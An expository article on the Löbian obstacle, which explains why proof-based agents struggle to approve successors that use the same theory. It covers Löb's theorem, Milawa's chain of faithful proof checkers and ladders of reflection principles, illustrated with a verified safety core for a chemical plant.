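# Proposed escapes from the Löbian obstacle for reasoners that must trust their successors

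## What the Löbian obstacle is

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in mathematical logic about machines that approve other machines. Suppose a machine acts only when it has a proof that the action is acceptable. It may consider building a second machine, or rewriting its own program, and the resulting machine will also act on its own proofs. The first machine seems unable to approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms, because a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in the 1950s implies that no consistent theory of reasonable strength can prove that whatever it proves is true. The first machine can then approve only a successor with weaker axioms, and that successor can approve only a weaker one still.

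Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem under this name in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Their wider subject was *tiling*. A reasoner tiles if it approves a successor built on the same design, which can approve another, and so on without end. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) begins its account of tiling with the trouble Löb's theorem caused for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion.

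### A core that checks proofs

Suppose a planning program proposes commands for a chemical plant, such as opening a valve or turning up a heater. The commands go first to a *verified core*, a small program that its engineers have proved correct. The core passes a command to the plant only if the planner supplies a proof that the command keeps the pressure in the main vessel below a fixed limit, and the core checks the proof and finds it valid.

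The planner can be as large and unreliable as one likes, because the engineers need to trust only the checker. Finding a proof may take any amount of ingenuity, but checking one only requires confirming that each line is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff likewise divided their agents into a part that suggests actions and a part that verifies them. This division depends on the fact that a valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns. One further fact can overturn a probability estimate, however, and a planner could choose which facts to present. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the online post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky (2013) gave this as the reason the division does not carry over to agents that maximise expected utility.

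What counts as a proof depends on a *theory* T, a fixed list of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. It can then decide whether any finite list of formulas is a proof. The core's theory contains *Peano arithmetic* (PA), which has a few axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction for every formula of the language. It also contains axioms that describe the plant as a step-by-step numerical simulation. Safe(c) is the sentence "as long as command c is in force, the pressure stays below the limit", where c records the command and the sensor readings at the time. The core's *acceptance rule*, which states exactly when it lets something through,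 is to pass c only after checking a proof of Safe(c) from T.

One possible command is "replace the core with this new one". The replacement is permanent, so the command is safe only if every command the new core allows is also safe. To prove this, T needs sentences about proofs as well as pressures. T has such sentences because a proof is a finite string of symbols, one can code any such string as a number, and checking the proof becomes a calculation with that number. "Some number codes a proof of φ from T" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, called the *provability statement* and written □φ.

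A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a core that used one would pass any command for which the planner wrote out a derivation. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and for sentences of arithmetic "true" means true in the *standard model*, the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because a consistent theory can still prove that a number with a certain property exists when no ordinary number has it. Such a theory has only non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones.

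For a pressure limit, T only needs to be consistent, provided that the plant axioms are accurate. If Safe(c) were false, the pressure would cross the limit at some step of the simulation. Running the simulation up to that step would yield a proof in T that the limit had been crossed, so T would be inconsistent if it also proved Safe(c). A consistent T therefore never proves a dangerous command safe. Consistency is not enough for a goal such as "the pressure eventually returns to normal", because no finite run of the simulation can refute it. For that kind of goal, the engineers need T to be sound.

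### Löb's theorem and its proof

The core would then have what it needs for the pressure limit if T proved its own consistency. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot do this if it is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the theorem concerns only what can be derived in T. People may still be able to establish T's consistency by another kind of conclusive argument, as they can for many theories. The plant's engineers may have excellent grounds for believing that T is consistent, but those grounds are not a proof from T, which is all the core accepts.

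Löb's theorem is more general. It came out of a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952: what follows about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability? Löb answered three years later with a result about every sentence A, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states for PA and which holds for T as well:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

Everything that PA proves is true of the natural numbers, so the implication "if PA proves A, then A" is true for every A. But PA proves this implication only when it already proves A, so the implication never lets PA prove anything new.

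The proof uses three facts about provability, now known as the Löb conditions:

- D1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property that the language of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to "this sentence has the property". Here the property is "if T proves the sentence, then A". Call the resulting sentence B. Now assume that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each line below.

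1. □A → A. This is the assumption.
2. B ↔ (□B → A). The diagonal lemma supplies B.
3. □(B → (□B → A)). Take the left-to-right half of line 2 and apply D1.
4. □B → □(□B → A). Apply D2 to line 3.
5. □B → (□□B → □A). Apply D2 again, inside line 4.
6. □B → □□B. This is D3.
7. □B → □A. Combine lines 5 and 6.
8. □B → A. Combine line 7 with the assumption in line 1.
9. B. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 2, so B follows.
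10. □B. Apply D1 to line 9.
11. A. Combine lines 8 and 10.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 8. Lines 2 to 7 hold for any A, true or false, whatever its subject. The three conditions still hold if we add axioms to T, as long as a machine can recognise them all, so adding axioms does not remove the obstacle. If A is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □A → A is equivalent to the claim that T does not prove 0 = 1, meaning that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves its own consistency only if T proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

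T also proves the theorem about itself, in the form □(□A → A) → □A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that did not consider arithmetic.

### The step that fails

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe the problem using a parent agent, A1, and a child, A0, that the parent might build. In the plant, A1 is the core now running and A0 is the program that would replace it. Both use the theory T and the same acceptance rule. For A1 to accept the replacement, the planner must supply a proof in T that the replacement is safe. The natural proof runs as follows.

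1. For every command c, if A0 passes c, then A0 has checked a T-proof of Safe(c).
2. So for every command c, if A0 passes c, then □Safe(c).
3. For every command c, if □Safe(c), then Safe(c).
4. So for every command c, if A0 passes c, then Safe(c).
5. So replacing A1 with A0 is safe.

Line 1 is ordinary program verification. One reads the source code of A0 and proves that every path to the plant goes through the proof checker. Line 2 adds only that any string a correct checker accepts is a proof. Given line 3, line 4 follows immediately, and line 5 follows from the meaning of the replacement command (leaving aside the moment of the switch).

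The argument breaks at line 3, which is a *reflection principle*, a statement that what a theory proves is true, here for sentences of the form Safe(c). If T proved it, T would also prove □Safe(c) → Safe(c) for each particular command c, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, Safe(c) for each one. One of those commands is to shut the relief valve and run the burner at full power. T contains an accurate simulation of the plant, so it also proves that this command is not safe, which makes T inconsistent. A parent can therefore reach line 4 by this route only if its theory is inconsistent, and since an inconsistent theory proves anything, the parent's approval would carry no information.

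The child may still be safe. If T is consistent, line 3 is true and A0 will keep the pressure down. The engineers can see this by reasoning outside T, but the parent, which has the same facts about the child's code, lacks the premise that T is consistent.

The proof can succeed if the two theories differ. If the child uses a theory T₀ and the parent uses T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is consistent, line 3 becomes "if T₀ proves Safe(c), then Safe(c)". The parent can prove this by the reasoning given above for why consistency suffices for a pressure limit. But the child has only T₀, so it cannot approve a grandchild that also uses T₀, and the grandchild must use a weaker theory. Adding more such reflection axioms to the starting theory does not prevent this, because the strengthened theory still falls under Löb's theorem. The name "Löbian obstacle" refers to this loss of strength at each generation.

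The argument needs a premise as general as line 3 because, for most upgrades worth having, the parent cannot work out in advance which commands the child will pass and prove each one safe directly. It could do so for a child that chooses among a dozen fixed valve settings, and then no obstacle would arise. But what the child passes will usually depend on sensor readings and on proposals that do not exist yet. And if the old core could settle each of the child's decisions beforehand, the upgrade would have little point, since people replace a system to get decisions the old one could not have reached. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this a design principle, under which the parent should reason about the child's actions only in general terms, with statements that begin "for every command". They called it Vingean, after Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who argued that people cannot predict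 in detail what a mind smarter than their own will do.

### Four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff listed four requirements for a satisfactory theory of self-approval. In the requirements' names, "trust" has a logical rather than psychological meaning: a machine trusts a theory when it can infer φ from "that theory proves φ".

*Indefinitely tiling trust* is the requirement that a core can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without limit. In the plant, the ten-thousandth upgrade should be approved on the same terms as the first. A large but finite supply of reflection axioms that each upgrade reduces does not meet this requirement, even if it would outlast the plant.

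*Reflectively coherent quantified belief* requires that whenever T proves that every instance of a statement about all numbers is provable in T, it also proves the statement itself. T might fail this requirement by proving "for every time step n, T proves that the pressure is below the limit at step n" but not "at every time step the pressure is below the limit".

Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, showed that no consistent theory containing PA can meet this requirement as it stands. Let φ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1", and reason inside T about an arbitrary n. If n does not code such a proof, T can verify this by a finite computation, so T proves φ(n). If n does code such a proof, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). Either way □φ(n) holds, so T proves that □φ(n) holds for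 every n. By the requirement, T would then prove that φ(n) holds for every n. But this statement expresses the consistency of T, which a consistent T cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Weaver still thought it reasonable to want a machine that treats a proof of "T proves every instance" as permission for whatever a proof of the general statement would permit. Since no choice of T will work, the remedy in his view should be sought in the conditions under which the machine may act.

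*Reflective trust* is a machine's trust in its own future conclusions. The core may have a short proof that a proof of Safe(c) exists, and even a recipe for writing that proof out, while the proof itself is astronomically long. The core has then shown that it could prove the command safe, but it cannot use this result because its acceptance rule requires a proof of Safe(c), and □Safe(c) does not yield one.

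*Naturalistic trust* extends the same demand to other machines in the world. In Weaver's example, a machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the theory that the machine itself uses, and to raise an alert when it finds one. When the alert comes, the machine may conclude only that a proof exists. The alert alone saves it no work, because before acting it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows how the check will end.

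The last two cases seem milder than the others. Weaver observed that changing the acceptance rule would resolve both, but not the problem with statements about all numbers.

### A way to expose a difficulty

In the announcement, Yudkowsky argued for having a self-modifying machine rely on proofs because risks accumulate, though he disclaimed any hope of absolute safety. Suppose that engineers test each new version statistically and that each upgrade carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic fault. After a thousand upgrades, the chance that none of them has introduced such a fault is about 37 per cent. A proof adds no fresh risk at each step, because if the axioms are true, so is the thousandth conclusion. Yudkowsky limited the point to changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents the machine's goals, and to the nearly deterministic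 environment of a computer chip. For the plant, however, the whole risk now lies in T and the simulation, and an axiom that misdescribes the relief valve will misdescribe it for every successor.

He also wrote that the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". It uses first-order logic because logicians have well-developed tools for reflection there, but he called that logic a poor fit for most of the world outside a chip. He compared the problem to chess, where a procedure that plays perfectly given unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, but someone who cannot describe even that procedure has not understood the problem. He acknowledged that nobody can be certain the analogy holds for self-modifying machines. According to the abstract, the paper's techniques avoid the obstacle but only partly address the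 underlying puzzles, and how a self-modifying agent that works with probabilities should decide remains an open question.

One reader objected under the announcement that a self-improving AI could resemble any of a vast number of models, such as the Chinese economy or a chess program that tunes its own weights, so work on a single model picked this early would almost surely be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that people can state exactly what a definite formalism fails to do, and that a list of five important properties it lacks would itself be progress. The objection is fairly strong as a forecast about AI systems in general, since hardly any of them choose their actions by proof. It applies much less to the plant's core, which only checks proofs in a fixed theory and will run into line 3 the first time someone sends it an upgrade.

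## Replacing the code of a checker while keeping its logic

Some upgrades never reach line 3. Suppose the plant's engineers want a checker that accepts shorter proofs. The new checker keeps the theory T but accepts in one line what used to take fifty. The engineers can then ask for a proof that the new checker is *faithful*, which is a weaker requirement than safety. A checker is faithful if every proof it accepts has a longer form that the old checker would also accept.

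To make this exact, let the planner submit the new checker C together with a translator t, a program that turns proofs in the new format into proofs in the old one. The claim to prove is then:

Faithful(C, t) means that, for every string x and every sentence φ, if C accepts x as a proof of φ, then the original checker accepts t(x) as a proof of φ.

T can prove sentences like this by ordinary induction on the length of x. For each new rule, the induction shows that if the translated premises are valid old-style proofs, the translated conclusion is too. The induction doesn't depend on whether φ is true, so it needs no reflection principle. It establishes only line 2 of the failed argument, that any command the new core passes has a T-proof of its safety.

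The core described so far would still reject the upgrade, because its acceptance rule requires a proof that the replacement is safe. The engineers have to add a second clause to the rule, under which the core installs C once it has checked a T-proof of Faithful(C, t). They thus decide in advance that a faithful checker is acceptable, and the core never has to derive this. They must also never change the loop that receives proposals, calls the current checker and applies the two clauses, referred to here as the *fixed top level*.

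Many upgrades fit the second clause, including faster code, more compact proof formats and built-in procedures for algebra. The planner needs no clause because nothing depends on it being correct. The upgrades that run into the Löbian obstacle are those that add an axiom T cannot prove, change the definition of Safe, rewrite the top level, or give control of the valves to a separate machine with its own rule.

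### Milawa

Jared Davis built a theorem prover called Milawa on this plan for his dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009). He began with a checker simple enough for people to review in the ordinary way, then added ten others on top of it, each more capable than the first. Milawa is a simplified relative of ACL2, an established theorem prover with powerful automation. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains how Milawa works and gives the evidence for its soundness.

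Milawa's trusted part, its kernel, is 1,700 lines of Lisp code, and the first 800 define the initial checker. A command called *switch* replaces the current checker with another. Before the kernel runs this command, the user must have proved that whenever the new checker accepts something as a proof of a formula, the initial checker accepts some fully detailed proof of the same formula. Davis and Myreen call this the fidelity claim. The current checker verifies the proof of the claim, but the claim always relates the new checker to the initial one, no matter how many switches came before.

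One of the simplest new rules derives "B or A" from "A or B" in a single step. The initial checker lacks this rule, but it accepts "not A or A" for any A, and it has a rule called cut, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". When C is A, cut gives "B or A". Davis wrote a small function that takes a detailed proof of "A or B" and adds these steps to it. He then proved that the function's output has the form of a proof, has the right conclusion, and passes the initial checker. Level 2 has 26 new rules of about this difficulty.

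Davis first hoped to verify the whole prover in primitive steps, but the proofs were far too large, so he used a series of levels. Each level adds rules that are simple enough for the level below to verify and that shorten the proofs needed for the level above. The table lists what each level added. Its last two columns cover a single theorem, the faithfulness of Milawa's procedure for evaluating expressions, whose proof the system wrote out for each level in turn. Sizes are in millions of conses, the ordered pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

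| Level | What it added | Proof size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | Construction failed | – |
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork, mostly for handling clauses | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Records of the assumptions used in rewriting | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | The core procedure for splitting into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
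| 7 | The full case-splitting tactic | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Records of the main rewriting steps | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Fast unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Fast conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining tactics | 27 | 163 |

At Level 1 the attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The check takes nearly nine hours at Level 2 but under three minutes by Level 11. In principle, Level 1 can still prove every formula that Level 11 can. The only gain is that more proofs are short enough to write down, which can determine whether a working system proves anything.

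The first switch was the hardest because Davis had to write the proof for Level 2 in primitive steps. That proof has 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes, out of 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes for the complete series.

Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that accepts no proofs would satisfy the fidelity claim, and that installing one would be safe but useless. In the plant it would be worse than useless, because the core could never approve another upgrade or the command that reopens a valve. Milawa's higher levels still accept all the lower-level steps, but this was a choice made for convenience, and the kernel does not require it.

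The fidelity claim concerns a function defined in Milawa's logic, but the kernel runs compiled code. Milawa generates that code from the same definition that the logic uses, so a successful run agrees with the function. This still requires trusting the kernel that generates the code. Davis's dissertation gave an informal argument for trusting it, and according to ACL2's *Milawa* documentation page, "at some level, its correctness is simply assumed".

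Magnus Myreen later removed most of that assumption with HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). He and Davis used it to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code obeys the logic, and that a purpose-built Lisp system called Jitawa runs the source code correctly as machine code. In the shorter paper titled *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis reported that the work turned up mistakes in the implementation but none that let Milawa prove a falsehood. They explained that HOL4 could do this because Milawa's logic is considerably weaker than higher-order logic. The final assurance therefore comes from proving a weaker theory sound in a stronger one, as when a parent's theory is stronger than its child's.

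Davis and Myreen still have to trust HOL4, the physical processor, the routines that read and print text, and a short C program that sets aside memory before the verified code starts. They also trust their mathematical model of the processor's instructions. This 64-bit model came from a 32-bit version that had been tested extensively on real hardware, but it had undergone fewer tests.

### One assumption for the whole chain

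The HOL4 proof covers any use of the switch command, including switches nobody has thought of yet. Davis and Myreen showed that each command preserves the property that every formula on the kernel's list of theorems is derivable in Milawa's logic. Their proof relies on higher-order logic, which is a strong assumption. A designer who has only T and the belief that T is consistent can prove a similar result. The derivation below is original and unpublished, so it deserves checking step by step.

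Let C₀ be the original checker. The core installs C₁ after C₀ accepts a proof of C₁'s faithfulness claim, then C₂ after C₁ accepts a proof of C₂'s claim, and so on. Every checker and translator must also fix the number of iterations of each loop before the loop starts, so they all halt.

1. For a given x and φ, a finite computation settles whether C accepts x as a proof of φ, and whether t(x) is an old-style proof of φ.
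2. So if a faithfulness claim is false, a particular x and φ refute it, and T can verify the refutation by calculation. If T also proved the claim, T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves only true faithfulness claims.
3. C₀ is faithful, with a translator that changes nothing.
4. Suppose Cₙ is faithful and accepts a proof of the claim for Cₙ₊₁. Translating that proof gives a T-proof of the claim, so by step 2 the claim is true and Cₙ₊₁ is faithful.
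5. By induction, every checker in the chain is faithful.

Every command that any generation passes therefore has a T-proof of its safety, and because Safe(c) is a sentence that a finite run can refute, the command is safe if the plant axioms are accurate. All five steps concern finite strings and computations on them, so they can be carried out in T with the added axiom "T is consistent". The designer assumes this consistency once, at the start, and the assumption covers every upgrade.

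The derivation would fail at step 2 if the fidelity claim were worded like Milawa's, which states that a detailed proof exists but names no translator. A counterexample would then be an accepted string whose conclusion has no detailed proof of any length, and no finite computation can establish that. Some consistent theories prove this kind of claim even when it is false. Let T* be T plus the false axiom "T is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, T* is consistent if T is. But T* proves that T proves everything, and therefore that T* does too. So T* proves the existential claim for every checker, including one that accepts any string as a proof of anything. To rule this out, the designer has to assume that T is *Σ₁-sound* (read "sigma-one sound"), which means that when T proves that some number has a property a computation can check, such a number really exists. This problem does not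 affect Milawa, because its logic has been proved sound in HOL4. Asking for an explicit translator is still easier, and Davis's proof-building functions already do most of the translation.

Let W be the statement that every checker in every chain the rule permits is faithful. The derivation shows that if T is consistent, W is true. Conversely, if T were inconsistent, C₀ would accept a proof of any claim, including a false one about a checker that accepts every string, and W would be false. Both halves of this argument can be proved in T, so T proves that W is equivalent to T's own consistency. A consistent T therefore cannot prove W without the designer's extra assumption, and no weaker assumption would be enough.

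T does, however, prove the sentence "for every n, T proves that Cₙ is faithful". The reasoning resembles Weaver's argument against quantified belief. Suppose T proves that Cₙ is faithful. If Cₙ is faithful, its translator converts the accepted proof about Cₙ₊₁ into a T-proof. If Cₙ is not faithful, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim about Cₙ₊₁. But T cannot remove the inner "T proves" and conclude that every Cₙ is faithful.

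T also proves that if the first core passes only safe commands, then so does every successor. This result may be more useful to the engineers. It holds because T refutes the safety of at least one command, so a first core that passed only safe commands would have to be working in a consistent theory. Anyone who already relies on the first core therefore takes on no new logical risk by permitting faithful upgrades.

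### Accepting a proof that a proof exists

Another escape is to leave the theory alone and loosen the rule for everything the core passes. Weaver considered a machine that acts on □A as well as on A. In the plant, the core would pass c once the planner had proved □Safe(c). This handles both the assistant's alert and the proof that is too long to write out. If one box is acceptable, then □□Safe(c) and any finite number of boxes presumably are too.

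The looser rule requires more than consistency. If T* replaced T, the core would pass every command, because T* proves that it proves everything. If the engineers assume that T is Σ₁-sound, then φ has a proof in T whenever T proves □φ, so the strict core could have passed the same command with a longer proof. The same holds with more boxes. The looser rule can therefore save an enormous amount of work, but it passes no upgrade that the strict rule would block in principle.

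Weaver gave a case that this rule misses, and credited the formulation to Cameron Freer. Suppose the machine proves "A or □A". It should act if A is true, and also if A is provable, since A is then true. But it may have no proof of A, or of A with any number of boxes in front. One example of A is the sentence "T is consistent". If T were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including this sentence. So T proves "T is consistent, or T proves that T is consistent", but a sound T proves neither half.

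One might add a clause that lets the core also act on a proof of "A or □A". The following calculation of what this means for upgrades is again original. Over T, the statement that a strict copy of the first core passes only safe commands is equivalent to T's consistency. By the example just given, T proves "A or □A" when A is this statement, so a core with the new clause could approve a successor that has the strict rule. To see whether it could also approve a successor with the new clause, let □ᵏA be A with k boxes in front, and suppose that a core accepts proofs of "A or □ᵏA". T proves that such a core is safe if and only if □ᵏ⁺¹(0 = 1) is false. For a sound T, a parent can then approve it only if the parent's own clause allows at least k + 1 boxes. A core that starts with ten boxes can approve a successor with nine, and the line ends after ten upgrades. The theory stays the same throughout,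 but each successor has a stricter acceptance rule than its parent. Allowing every finite number of boxes does not help, because any proof the parent checks uses a particular number of boxes, and the copy also accepts proofs that use more.

Weaver also considered deleting the boxes, so that the machine would read every sentence with each "it is provable that" removed. This fails because PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. Without the provability claim, that theorem becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

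A more permissive rule would put no limit on the boxes and refer to itself. The core accepts φ if T proves φ, or if T proves that this rule accepts φ. Write Acc(φ) for "the rule accepts φ". T proves □Acc(φ) → Acc(φ) by the definition of the rule, so T proves Acc(φ) by Löb's theorem, with Acc(φ) as the sentence A. This works for every φ, so even though T is still consistent, the rule accepts everything, including the command to shut the relief valve and run the burner at full power.

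A theory is also inconsistent if it has, for every A, the axiom "if this theory proves A, then A", because by Löb's theorem it then proves every A, including 0 = 1. Weaver pointed out that adding a truth predicate does not help either, because a consistent one of the usual kind covers only the old system and not proofs that use the predicate. He proposes replacing formal provability with a looser notion he calls assertibility.

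### Why no gate passes every improvement

A faithfulness clause will reject some good upgrades, because a checker can be faithful without anyone having a proof that it is. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that a similar limitation is unavoidable. They consider a current program p, a proposed replacement q, and a gate, which is a program that always halts and outputs yes or no. They wanted a gate that outputs yes exactly when q is a genuine improvement on p.

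The proof that there is none uses about the simplest possible measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that scores 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate approves q and 1 if the gate rejects it. A standard theorem of computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. So q is an improvement on p exactly when the gate rejects it.

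Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. They also show that two variations fail. The first is a search program that only has to return some improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. It fails even if it can read the code that generates the list. The second is a gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time. It fails because a slower program could try every sequence of coin flips and so recover a gate that makes no errors.

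The theorem applies to a single gate that must judge every candidate correctly. It does not apply to the plant's core, which isn't meant to recognise all good checkers. The core checks one submitted proof and rejects the checker unless the proof is valid. The same trick applied to the core gives a checker that becomes unfaithful if the core accepts a certain string as proof of the checker's faithfulness. A consistent T has no proof of a false faithfulness claim, so the core rejects the string and the checker stays faithful. The core has then rejected a harmless upgrade, but perhaps only temporarily. Its rejection of the string is a finite computation that T can verify, so a different proof may get the same checker accepted.

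The limit from Rice's theorem is also separate from the Löbian obstacle. Designers can usually avoid the strange candidates that the theorem concerns by proposing something more transparent, but the Löbian obstacle blocks even an exact copy of the core, which is about as transparent as a candidate can be.

Moser and colleagues recover a perfect search program by limiting the length of each test and the number of proposals. The guarantee then applies only to the score on the limited test, and they construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. Faithful checkers cannot drift like this, because each claim covers every string of any length and compares the new checker with the original, so small errors cannot add up.

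### The dispute over a fixed top level

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed top level is good enough. Supporters note that designers need to verify only the programs they choose to write, and can write them with verification in mind. Program analysis already works on fairly complicated software, for instance by grouping a program's infinitely many possible states into a finite number of cases. On this view, if the outermost level of a learning system stays fixed, everything beneath it can still become very capable, and the system is easier to prove things about than one that can rewrite itself completely.

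Their opponents reply that such methods work by following a program's particular variables and loops, which nobody can do for a machine that a distant successor will design on principles no one has discovered. The only available argument is general: the millionth machine is safe because its predecessor approves only safe machines, and so on back to the first. People rely on that argument when they judge the first machine safe, so it seems odd to build a machine that cannot follow it. A powerful learning system may also contain processes that modify it even if its designers did not plan for this, so the top level could change despite being called fixed.

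For checkers, the chain derivation answers much of the first reply. The designer makes the general argument once, using the consistency of T, and it holds for checkers that the designer will never see and could not understand. No core has to repeat the argument, but it depends on every change going through the second clause. The way the engineers build the plant determines whether some other process can reach the valves, and proofs about checkers can't rule that out.

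The disagreement is about whether a successor will ever need something that the fixed level rules out. Suppose the plant acquires a second reactor, and predicting its pressure requires a mathematical axiom that T cannot prove. A checker that uses the axiom is not faithful to the old one, because some of its proofs have no translation. The engineers can examine the axiom and restart the chain with a stronger theory, and if they are always available to do this, a fixed level will probably be enough. Faithfulness does not help a core that has to approve such a change by itself. The core would have to prove that what the new theory proves about the plant is true, which is line 3 again with a stronger theory in it.

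## Adding reflection principles and what they cost

If T cannot prove line 3, the engineers can add it as an axiom. The core then uses a theory stronger than T and can approve successors that use T. Logicians have studied such axioms since the 1930s and can say how much each one strengthens a theory, so the engineers can work out how much weaker each successor will be.

### The principles and their formulas

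In the formulas below, □ means provability in T, and □φ(n) means that T proves φ of the particular number n. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives the two reflection schemas in this form.

- *Consistency*, written Con(T), is the single sentence ¬□(0 = 1).
- *Local reflection*, Rfn(T), is □φ → φ, with one axiom for each sentence φ.
- *Uniform reflection*, RFN(T), is ∀n (□φ(n) → φ(n)), with one axiom for each formula φ(n).
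- *Restricted reflection* is either schema, limited to sentences of a stated form.

Logicians classify sentences by their quantifiers. A Π₁ ("pi-one") sentence has the form ∀n R(n), where a computation can check R(n) for any given n. A Σ₁ sentence has the form ∃n R(n), and a Π₂ sentence has the form ∀m ∃n R(m, n). For example, "the pressure is below the limit at every step" is Π₁, and "after every disturbance the pressure returns to normal" is Π₂. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, classify the safety of programs in general as Π₁, because a program is safe if no input leads to a violation after any number of steps. One violation is enough to refute such a claim, but passing a finite number of tests does not prove it.

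The difference between local and uniform reflection matters because line 3 begins with "for every command c". Local reflection supplies the implication for each command separately, and a single proof can use only finitely many of those axioms. For most goals, these are not enough to prove the general statement, which uniform reflection gives directly.

### Why consistency is enough for the pressure limit

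For Π₁ sentences the engineers need neither schema, because Con(T) is equivalent over T to reflection for all Π₁ sentences. The proof that Con(T) implies this reflection generalises the earlier argument about the pressure limit. Let φ be ∀n R(n), and suppose that T proves φ but R(n) fails for some n. The check on that n can be carried out in T, so □¬R(n), and therefore □¬φ. Together with □φ, this gives □(0 = 1), which Con(T) rules out. Conversely, reflection for all Π₁ sentences implies Con(T), because reflection for 0 = 1 amounts to Con(T).

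Kang and Kim make the first argument from outside T, but it also works inside T, because T proves that whenever a computation gives a result, T proves that it gives that result. (Condition D3 is the case where the computation checks a proof.) The argument still works if R also mentions a command c, so T with the single added axiom Con(T) proves line 3 for every command at once.

The same reasoning shows that uniform reflection for Σ₁ sentences is enough for Π₂ goals. If T proves ∀m ∃n R(m, n), it proves ∃n R(m, n) for each particular m. Each of these is a Σ₁ sentence, so reflection implies that they are all true, and therefore that ∀m ∃n R(m, n) is true.

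A parent that has only Con(T) learns very little else about its child. The theory T*, described earlier, is T plus the false axiom "T is inconsistent". T proves Gödel's second theorem, so T with Con(T) proves that T* is consistent, and a core using T with Con(T) could approve a successor that uses T*. Despite its false axiom, the successor would never pass a command that breaks the pressure limit. But it could pass a command that restores normal pressure only after a search finds a contradiction in T, because T* proves that the search will succeed. If T is consistent, the search never finds a contradiction and the pressure never returns to normal.

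### A tower of theories

T+1 is the theory T with the added axiom Con(T), which states that T is consistent. T+2 adds the axiom that T+1 is consistent, and so on for each whole number. T+ω combines all these theories, where ω is the first *ordinal* after the whole numbers. Ordinals continue the whole numbers into the infinite. After ω come ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The theory at each successor ordinal, such as ω+1, adds an axiom that the theory just below it is consistent, and the theory at each limit ordinal, such as ω, combines all the theories below it.

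A core at level α can approve a core at level β if β is less than α. T+α then contains or implies the axiom that T+β is consistent, so by the previous proof, any command that T+β proves safe is safe.

A parent that reasons in T+α cannot approve a core at level β if β is α or higher. Line 3 for T+β implies that T+β is consistent, because T refutes the safety of at least one command and an inconsistent theory would prove that command safe. T+β contains every axiom of T+α, so a parent that proved line 3 could also prove T+α consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out if T+α is consistent.

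Every approval therefore lowers the level. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so every chain of approvals is finite, however high it starts.

Suppose the plant's first core uses T+3. It can approve a successor that uses T+2, which can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The fourth core can't approve any further core of this kind, but it can still switch to a faster checker under the faithfulness clause without dropping a level.

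The successors also approve fewer commands. For example, a command might keep the burner low unless a search finds a contradiction in T, in which case it turns the burner to full power. T proves that the command's safety is equivalent to T's consistency, so the core using T+1 approves it but the core using T does not. The example is artificial, since ordinary valve settings never depend on whether T is consistent. Two other losses are more practical. If an upgrade turns out badly, the new core cannot approve a return to the old one, because the old one has the stronger theory. And if a second reactor has a core at the same level, neither core can approve handing its valves to the other.

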